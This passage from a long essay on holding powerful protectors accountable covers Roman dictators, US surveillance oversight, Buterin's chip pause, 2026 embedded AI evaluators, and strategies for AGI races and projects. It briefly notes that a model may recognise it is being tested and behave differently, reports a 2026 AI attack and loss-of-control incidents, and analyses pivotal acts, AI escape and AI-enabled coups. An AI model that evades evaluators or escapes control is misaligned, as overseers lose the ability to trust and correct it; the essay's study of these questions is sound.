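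Swire's argument applies less well to a model that can hack. Publishing code shows programmers what to repair, but publishing the model also gives every attacker skilled help, and nobody can withdraw it. A short period of restricted access followed by wider release therefore seems better for software than immediate release, provided the companies use the time to repair programs that small organisations depend on and help them install the fixes.

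The same schedule could be dangerous in biology. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the correction to every customer, but nobody can update the human immune system that way. So a model that designs pathogens would be nearly as dangerous three months after its first restricted release as on the day of that release.

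## Accountability: holding a powerful protector to rules

A company that restricts its best hacking model decides whom to defend, and those it leaves out have nobody to appeal to. A world authority that policed dangerous technology would make similar decisions about far more people. If the world does need a strong protector, safety depends largely on whether other people can make that protector follow rules.

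Grant and Keohane define accountability as requiring agreed standards, information, and sanctions such as budget cuts or the dismissal of leaders. Each is of little use without the other two. For example, a judge with perfect evidence of a crime can do little if the accused commands the only army.

### Why strong powers escape

Grant and Keohane think that bodies such as the World Bank, which critics of globalisation often say answer to nobody, are among the most accountable organisations in world politics, though they answer mainly to powerful governments. Governments fund the World Bank, sit on its board and can remove its officials. Joseph Stiglitz, the bank's chief economist, had to leave after he severely antagonised the United States.

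Great powers are much harder to hold to account, because they don't need anyone else's money and can ignore most foreign courts. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that its attack on Iraq was legitimate. The American government went ahead, since it had enough support at home to ignore criticism from abroad.

A protector able to stop a great power would be more like a great power than like the World Bank. Its founders could try to keep it dependent by funding it one year at a time and making it borrow its troops from member states. The English parliament gained much of its power over the king in the seventeenth century by controlling his money. But this dependence would also let a rich member that wants to break the rules deprive the protector of money.

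Elections are the usual sanction inside a democracy, but a world protector would face no electorate. Grant and Keohane cite a 1990s survey of 70 countries in which only 15 per cent of people identified mainly with their continent or the world.

### Who guards the guards

Even where sanctions exist, someone has to apply them honestly. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. If those guards need guarding, so do their guards, and so on. In his Nobel prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) observed that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

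Hurwicz suggested that a few guards could form a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched. Hurwicz said this works if watching makes people honest. Otherwise the three guards could share the treasure. Each guard therefore needs a reason to expose the guard they watch.

Self-interest can provide that reason. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Similarly, an official who has seen voters throw out a corrupt predecessor may decide to stay honest. Hurwicz also believed that some people, whom he called "intervenors", are honest by conviction and powerful enough to stop others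 from cheating, though he thought they might be rare.

More guards help only if they act independently. Suppose each guard independently has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a plot. With three guards, the chance that at least one exposes it is 49 per cent, and with ten it is 89 per cent. But if all ten owe their jobs to the same person, they may all keep quiet. It is better to have guards who gain from one another's disgrace, such as an opposition party, a newspaper and a rival agency.

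Hurwicz also warned against considering only legal actions. A constitution may let a council dismiss the commander of a protective force, but the commander can respond by arresting the council. The rule is safe only if the commander would be worse off arresting the council than accepting dismissal. Some rules never meet that condition in a given society, and Hurwicz gave the American ban on alcohol as an example.

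### Rome's six-month dictators

For about three centuries, the Roman republic gave one man enormous power in emergencies and got it back afterwards. When a war or revolt became dangerous enough, the Senate asked one of the two consuls, the republic's chief magistrates, to name a dictator. The consul normally chose somebody else. The dictator had to resign when he finished his task, or after six months at most. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks.

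A dictator who went beyond his task could get into trouble. The historian Livy, writing more than three centuries later, tells of Lucius Manlius, who became dictator in 363 BC to hammer a ceremonial nail into a temple wall during a plague. Manlius tried to raise an army for a war instead. The tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens, made him resign, and one of them prosecuted him the following year. The prosecutor dropped the case after Manlius's son threatened him with a knife.

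The Romans appointed no dictators between 202 and 82 BC. Then the general Sulla captured Rome and had himself made dictator with no time limit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, rewrote the constitution and retired within a few years. Julius Caesar, who also won a civil war, became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC, a few weeks before a group of senators murdered him.

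The standards were as clear as ever, and everyone in Rome knew that Sulla had stayed for more than six months, but the sanction failed. An early dictator's soldiers were citizens who would soon go home to their farms and had little to gain by helping him rule their own city. By Sulla's time, soldiers served for years and relied on their general for land and loot, and the Senate had no army that could make Sulla leave.

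Sulla and Caesar each took Rome by force before becoming dictator, so they are poor evidence that temporary powers turn their holders into tyrants. Machiavelli, who admired the dictatorship, blamed the republic's fall partly on its habit of extending generals' commands year after year. The founders of a modern protector might therefore worry less about the wording of an expiry date than about whom the protector's officers will obey when that date arrives.

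### American intelligence since 1975

American intelligence agencies failed in a different way, because the United States had working courts and elections throughout. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church found that the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. It also found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail, and that telegraph companies had given copies of international telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors for thirty years. Church warned that if a dictator ever took over, the NSA's interception technology would leave Americans "no place to hide".

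Congress then tried to provide all three parts of accountability. It set up permanent committees to oversee the agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get a warrant from a new secret court before wiretapping suspected spies and terrorists inside the country, and made unauthorized wiretapping a crime.

From 1979 to 2012 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved more than 33,000 applications and rejected 11. The number of rejections understates the court's scrutiny, because the government often revised or withdrew weak applications before a judge ruled on them. The court's chief judge reported in 2013 that about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period had changed substantially.

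After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly let the NSA intercept some calls and emails without court approval. Newspaper reporters revealed this in 2005. Congress did not punish anyone, and in 2008 it made much of the surveillance legal and gave the telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. The records listed whom people called and when, but not what they said. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the collection since 2006. The law let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and the judges had secretly accepted that this could cover everyone's call records, so citizens could no longer tell from the published law what their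 government could do.

The overseers also had poor information. In 2009 a judge learned from the government that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules for the phone records from the beginning. The court had no inspectors of its own. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so.

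Once the public knew, the sanctions worked fairly well against the programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled the collection illegal in May 2015, and Congress ended it the next month. The sanctions did not reach the people responsible. Clapper kept his job, while prosecutors charged Snowden with espionage and he stayed in Russia.

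The secret court and the congressional committees still exist, but some oversight depends on the president's goodwill. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the oversight board, which left it with one member, too few to begin new investigations.

### Power that people cannot contest

Before Snowden's leaks, people who suspected that the NSA was watching them had little chance in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law by five votes to four. The lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages, and the government would not tell them whether it had. The leaks provided the missing proof for the phone records programme. One document was an order to the telephone company Verizon, and the American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon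 customer, so it could show that the programme affected it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the earlier situation even if the NSA had never misused any records. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree when someone can interfere in their lives at will, whether or not that person does so. His example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never use the whip, but the slave still has to keep him in a good mood. In Pettit's view, power stops dominating people when they can effectively contest how its holder uses it.

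Pettit's argument is a problem for the High-tech Panopticon, Bostrom's imagined system of universal surveillance, even if its officers only ever stop real plotters. The people wearing its surveillance tags are still at the officers' mercy unless they can find out why an officer questioned them, take the case to an independent judge and win.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. A gang of neighbours could always combine to attack someone, and nobody thinks this possibility alone makes everyone unfree. This is a fair point about neighbours who have no such plans, but it is less reassuring about a surveillance agency, which already has the staff, equipment and recordings and could change its policy quickly.

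A protector could let people contest its power without revealing its current work. It could tell people a few years later that it had watched them, and compensate them for mistakes. A lawyer with a security clearance could argue against the government in secret hearings. The US Congress adopted a limited version of this in 2015, when it told the surveillance court to appoint outside advisers in cases that raise significant new legal questions.

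### Citizens who watch back

Courts and committees are easier to ignore when nobody outside them cares. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong. People live under feuds and oppressive customs if the state is weak, and under a despot if the state is strong but society is weak. The narrow corridor lies between these conditions, and in it citizens organise to control the new abilities that the state gains. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

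One example is ancient Athens, which built up its government while giving citizens new ways to control powerful men. Once a year, Athenians could vote to banish somebody for ten years without having to prove that he had done anything wrong. They banished Themistocles, who had led them to victory over the Persian fleet.

The theory is difficult to test because their evidence is mostly historical narrative and it is hard to measure a society's strength without looking at how free it is. If the theory is right, though, governments could expand a world protector's powers only as fast as people learn to control them. An international force might take ten years to build, but a world public able to restrain it might take generations, as Niebuhr would have expected. Governments might not have that long if someone discovers a black ball, such as an easy way to make nuclear weapons.

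In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science fiction writer David Brin asks readers to imagine two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, anybody can look through any camera, including those inside the police stations. Brin thinks the cameras are coming anyway, so citizens should insist on the second city.

Bystander videos have partly tested his idea. When George Floyd died in Minneapolis in May 2020, the police first announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". But Darnella Frazier, a seventeen-year-old bystander, had filmed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. Good information does not guarantee a sanction, however. In 1992 a California jury acquitted four officers of nearly all charges even though a bystander had filmed them beating Rodney King.

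The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that equal information doesn't produce equal power. A policeman who learns someone's name can look up that person's record and arrest him, while a citizen who learns the policeman's name can do much less. Dangerous technology also limits how far Brin's proposal can be applied. An inspectorate could publish its budget and a list of the sites it had visited, but it should not let everyone watch its scientists handle a pathogen.

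### Chips that need permission to run

In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes an automatic sanction for AI, an emergency hardware pause. Manufacturers would build a security chip into new industrial AI hardware, which would stop running unless three major international bodies each supplied a digital signature every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. Buterin wants the pause to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent.

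The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not switch off one country's computers and leave another's running. Armies could not easily get exemptions either. Each body would also have a reason to be careful, because a needless shutdown would hurt its own supporters. The scheme resembles one of Hurwicz's examples of enforcement without guards, a device that slashes the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit.

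Requiring fewer signatures to keep the machines running makes needless shutdowns rarer, but it also makes a shutdown less likely in a real emergency. Suppose each of three bodies independently has a 2 per cent chance each year of refusing to sign for a bad reason, perhaps because criminals steal its key. If one refusal is enough to stop the machines, the chance of a needless shutdown is about 6 per cent a year. If it takes two, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if each body has a 70 per cent chance of recognising a real emergency, requiring only one refusal would stop the machines in 97 per cent of real emergencies, while requiring two would stop them in only 78 per cent.

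The hardware would support sanctions much better than the other parts of accountability. Buterin gives the bodies only a rough standard for refusing, namely signs that AI close to superintelligence risks catastrophic damage. They would also need to know what was happening inside laboratories, and the chips would not provide that information. Somebody would have to inspect the factories for hidden ways around the lock, and countries that make their own chips could leave it out. The proposal has not been built, and Buterin calls it a temporary stopgap, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop within five years.

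### The accord and the embedded evaluators

AI companies have begun with information instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord encouraged each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

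Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, with about the same access as employees. Outside testers had often seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a new model internally. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

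Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic has since carried out much of its promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The team's six members have company computers and office space, and staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de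 empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

OpenAI's arrangements are weaker. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, and Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing the company's own safety tests. METR is examining its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire is studying models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites a critic who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has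 not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This term does protect the public, because readers should be able to tell a report that found no problems from one whose writers could not look for them.

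Hurwicz's circle would also need employees willing to talk to the evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward.

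Evaluators' financial ties to the laboratories they assess are another weak point. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own funding.

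### What happens after a bad report

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But a bank does not choose its examiners, and they work for public regulators who can order the bank to change or even close it. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

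Embarrassment is still a kind of sanction. An embarrassed company can lose customers and recruits, and embarrassment may matter more to a company about to sell shares to the public. It works less well if every rival has similar problems and customers have nowhere better to go.

Overseers may not use the legal powers they have. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but didn't force the bank to fix them in time.

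A 2026 Illinois law requires some AI developers to undergo audits. Unlike a voluntary accord, which a company can abandon when an audit becomes inconvenient, the law is binding. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one, and it may treat a fine that is small relative to its revenue as an ordinary business expense.

Courts and prosecutors may do more, because they can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested these claims yet. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry. But the lawsuit and the investigation both began after the attack, and if an AI system caused a catastrophe, a lawsuit would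 come too late to prevent the harm.

### Secrecy and speed

Supporters of strong containment may say that it cannot work under this much scrutiny. A published method for making a pathogen helps terrorists, and an agency that must explain every raid in advance will warn its targets. An attack may also be over before a committee can meet.

The American record suggests that governments need less secrecy than officials usually claim. The NSA had good reason to hide which phone numbers it was investigating, but much less reason to hide that the government thought the law allowed it to collect everyone's records. A protector can publish its rules, its budget and the number of people it has stopped, while keeping its targets and technical methods secret. Overseers with security clearances can see what stays secret, but they also need a way to tell the public that something is wrong, which Senator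 Wyden lacked.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, even publishing the rule would be dangerous, because a law against combining glass, metal and a battery would tell everyone how to make a bomb. Only a few people could safely know why the police were seizing batteries. The protector could watch, bribe or replace such a small group fairly easily, so accountability would be weakest where the case for central power is strongest.

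Overseers can also run out of time when nobody is hiding anything. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Longer visits would help, but people will never read everything that thousands of fast agents write. They will need AI systems to do some of the watching, and then someone has to check those systems, which is Juvenal's problem again. Using models from rival developers might help, unless they share the same faults.

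It is easier to combine speed with oversight when an action can be undone. American law lets the attorney general approve emergency wiretaps immediately, as long as the government applies to the surveillance court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally can't use what it heard. A protector could similarly freeze a shipment of DNA or lock a laboratory at once, then release or reopen it if a judge disagreed a week later.

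Nobody can reverse a bombing or a pathogen release, so accountability after the act can only deter, and a leader who expects to win or die may not care about a later trial. Such acts need a check beforehand, such as requiring a second person to agree. That slows the decision somewhat, and to keep a nuclear launch fast, American law has so far let the president order one without anyone else's agreement.

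## Artificial intelligence: one project, several or an international one

Some of the people who worry most about artificial intelligence think a single careless developer could build an AI system that nobody can control. They therefore want a careful developer to build advanced AI first and use it to stop all other developers, an act that would itself be irreversible.

### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2022 that the first laboratory to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, would have no safe way to stop others from causing a disaster with it. Suppose that laboratory is careful. Other laboratories will probably have AGI within a year or so, and volunteers who share their code online may follow. To prevent a disaster, the careful laboratory has to stop every one of them, in every country,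 which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act". Having its AI improve public debate with well-argued posts on social media would not stop them. His example of something that would work is destroying all the GPUs in the world, the chips on which developers train AI. An AI able to do that would have to do things its makers could not work out for themselves, so they could not rely on it being too weak to cause harm.

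The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected that intending such an act is dangerous even if nobody carries it out. Once rivals learn that a laboratory means to destroy their chips, they have a reason to finish their own AI first, and perhaps to destroy everyone else's chips. The laboratory would also need staff willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders to save the world. Their boss could never rule out that one of them would leave with a copy of the AI to pursue a different plan for saving the world.

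Critch agreed that humanity needs to change course, but he wanted many institutions to make the change piece by piece. He imagined an "immune system" in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices, and several governments might install them on their own territory. He expected this to cause less alarm because no single institution would be forcing a drastic change on the world.

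Yudkowsky replied by asking how the world dictatorship running the devices would monitor every computer and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He thought Critch's plan sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. He said he had talked about burning chips to be frank about how frightening these things are.

Yudkowsky is right about the pulse devices. They resemble Drexler's active shield against dangerous replicators, and whoever decided what counted as a rogue AI could use them against anyone's computers. But companies can make their software more secure without a world authority, and each improvement helps even if some countries do nothing. The disagreement is largely about how much such measures can protect the world.

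A reader who sided with Yudkowsky pointed out that "safer" can mean less likely to cause harm or more likely to prevent it. American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the chance that a bad test would hurt someone, but the lack of tests did much more harm. A laboratory that has to consult many institutions may similarly be less likely to cause a disaster but more likely to act too late to prevent one.

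Whether a pivotal act reduces the danger also depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is without it. Suppose the act has an even chance of preventing a catastrophe and causes one if it fails. The risk with the act is then 50 per cent, which is nearly half the risk without it if that was 95 per cent, but five times the risk if it was 10 per cent.

### The case for a national project

A government could try to get ahead of everyone else more openly than a private laboratory could. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and that it would then automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence. He argued that a country with superintelligence would completely dominate countries without it, so the United States and its allies could not let China develop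 it first.

Aschenbrenner did not think a start-up could handle such a technology or keep it from Chinese spies. He expected the American government to step in by 2027 or 2028 with something like the Manhattan Project. He also argued that a comfortable lead would make development safer, because a country only weeks ahead would have to rush, while one further ahead could use some of its lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

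In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner's argument, like the original case for the atomic bomb, has the weakness that it depends on what the rival is doing. But China, unlike wartime Germany, has companies that openly compete to build advanced AI.

### Three barriers to winning a race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence for the sake of argument, and concludes that those assumptions make the race self-defeating. To give one country a decisive military advantage, superintelligence would have to stop other countries from retaliating with nuclear weapons. It would also have to arrive in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interrupt it.

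The prospect of such a leap gives rivals a reason to attack before it happens. Chinese or Russian leaders who expected to lose their nuclear deterrent might decide that a limited strike on American data centres was less risky than waiting, especially if hackers could carry it out. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players regularly went to war when they fell behind.

The Americans could avoid this danger if China hadn't realised what superintelligence could do, but then the Americans would have no need to race. They could try to keep the project secret, but its enormous use of electricity and equipment would be hard to hide, and Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project. If Chinese spies got in, China could copy the work and keep pace. China might also hold back because it thought it could win, but the race would then have to be so close that neither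 side could spare time for safety.

If the project survived all this, its managers would still have to control the system they had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the managers are to fail, but they argue that a sudden leap in capability is the worst case. A method that controls one system may not work on a far more capable one, and researchers would have very little time to invent a new method. A system that can defeat the world's armies would also do the most harm if it escaped.

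The last barrier is domestic. The few people in charge of a superintelligence that obeyed them would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the American army as over China. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on the wisdom of the constitution's framers. But the framers' system works by setting officials with comparable powers against one another, and a hurried, secret project would leave little time to design similar checks.

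This criticism applies only to people who expect a sudden and decisive leap in AI. Someone who wants American companies to stay ahead for ordinary commercial and military reasons can ignore most of it, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. But that person can't also argue that coming second would put the country at China's mercy.

### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman think winning an AI race is so dangerous that neither side should want to race if the other does not. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. Many people instead think countries will race even if all of them would prefer not to.

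In their numerical example (after correcting what looks like a misprint), each country gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, very little trust is enough, because a country does better to refrain if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to refrain too.

In another of their examples, the United States would need much more trust in China to refrain from building a superintelligence. It thinks that if it builds one, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it refrains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and it would refrain only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one. If it put its own chance of losing control at 50 per cent, it would need to be only 50 per cent sure. The risks of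 war and of a coup at home are also reasons not to build, but nobody knows how large they are.

A government that put humanity first would be more cautious. Arthur Compton of the Manhattan Project later said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman do not expect governments to think like this. They want inspections to give each side enough confidence to refrain out of self-interest.

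Some argue that inspections can work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy. That seems too optimistic. The models whose hacking abilities worried their own developers in 2026 were also commercial products, and the same data centre can serve customers one month and train a more dangerous model the next. Inspectors would face the same problem that led the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to propose that an international body own the uranium plants.

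### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They also expected rivals to attack a country that was about to dominate the world with AI, but thought the threat of attack could keep the peace.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that rival powers could deter each other from making a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival making a bid would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If that failed, it might use cyberattacks on the data centres or the power stations that supply them, and finally bombs. Each side would know that its bid would fail, so neither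 would make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought great powers were already roughly in this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They advised governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists.

The plan doesn't need a world authority or much trust, and it doesn't let any single country win. But sabotage of this kind has a mixed record. Around 2010, a computer worm that experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret. Neither Iran nor Iraq could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb project in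 the 1940s, even though it was then the only country with the bomb.

Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer trigger. Nobody could miss the destruction of a city, but a bid for superintelligence may look just like the training of an ordinary commercial model. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a bid in a given year. Spies recognise 90 per cent of bids, but in a year without one they have a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. About two-thirds of all alarms would then be false. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a country that had made no bid, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late. The experts who believed in the missile gap were wrong about the number of missiles, which are much easier to count than ideas for better software.

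The threat to bomb a few enormous data centres also weakens as AI becomes cheaper to train, because bombing them wouldn't stop a training method that works on many small ones.

### One Western project or several

Western governments could leave AGI development to competing companies or merge it into a single project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared these options in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI.

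A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Competition between companies can also encourage safety, since rivals look for faults in one another's products and may publish safety research to look responsible, and customers may prefer a safer system. Governments could also regulate the race without merging the companies.

The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose American companies would reach superhuman AI in 24 months and China in 30. If a merger pooled all the American companies' chips and cut their time to 18 months, their lead would grow from 6 months to 12, and they could use some of the extra time for safety. But China might respond with its own merger and finish in 24 months. The lead would then be 6 months again, and superhuman AI would arrive 6 months earlier.

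Merging the American projects might not speed them up, because large government projects tend to be bureaucratic and a single project may try fewer ideas. China might also try to slow the merged project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. And if the American government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, stopping and letting China catch up would be politically hard.

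A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. It would also be a more tempting target and might face serious attacks sooner. Forethought suggests that a merger would therefore do more to keep AI models from criminals and minor states than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

A merger would most clearly concentrate power. Fewer people outside the project would know enough about advanced AI to recognise wrongdoing. The project would have no competitors forcing it to sell its best systems, so everyone else might have to use weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. Its founders could reduce these problems, for example by letting many firms sell services based on its models. But those arrangements would last only as long as the people in charge wanted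 them, whereas a company with rivals has to serve its customers to survive.

Hadshar and Davidson thought it very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad. They tentatively guessed that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They thought nobody should be very confident in favour of a merger, and they recommended work on making both arrangements, a single project or several, safer.

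Their verdict depends partly on how well governments can regulate the companies. If several companies cut corners and the government can't stop them, merging them into a single project looks better. The accidents of 2026 make that worry more serious, although a single project could have similar accidents and could hide them more easily.

### An international project

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the board of the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government, even if nobody meant to create one. The builders would have to decide whom the AGI obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to build an army, disarm every other country without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a rival. It could choose to share its power,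 but nobody could force it to.

MacAskill thinks this possibility is serious enough to affect how people should design a project, though he doesn't claim that it will happen. AI might improve slowly, or the project might depend on suppliers who could hold it back. A private company would be least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over.

For this reason he prefers a government-led project to a private one. Company boards have no experience of governing countries, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. He also prefers a project led by several governments to one led by a single government, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

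He would limit control to democracies. The United States is unlikely to join a project that gives every country an equal say, and voters elsewhere might not protect freedom. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people said rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern their country, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

MacAskill also argues that most of the benefit comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from a single ruler to an electorate of 100 million multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while extending the vote to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only another 80. These ratios are a poor measure of fairness, though they may be a reasonable measure of the variety of views a government hears. The 7.9 billion people without a vote would live under a power they could not contest, which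 is what Pettit means by domination.

Allocating votes within the coalition is also difficult. If every person had one vote, a country might gain control by increasing its population quickly, perhaps with digital citizens. One vote per country would give each person in about a hundred smaller countries at least a hundred times as much voting power as an American. MacAskill therefore suggests giving larger countries more votes and then fixing the shares, though he admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations change.

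He wants the first arrangement to expire, so that members can replace it with a better one. His model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 under interim rules. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes and accepted a limit of 40 per cent in the permanent agreement. But communications satellites gave it no way to force its decisions on the other members. A government that controlled most of a superintelligence would have much less reason to renegotiate.

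Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their independence. Forethought accepts that without these, those countries might steal the technology, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. The benefits could start at once, but the promises would be hard to make credible, because the people making them would soon be able to break them without penalty. Stalin would have had the same doubt about an American promise to give up the bomb later. Admitting China to the project would ease its fears, but MacAskill is reluctant to give an authoritarian government a share of control.

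### A coup without soldiers

Someone who wants to rule could take control of any of these projects. In the past, such a person needed many helpers. Sulla relied on his soldiers, and Stalin on officials who owed him their careers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI better than the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons could remove the need for helpers, even in established democracies.

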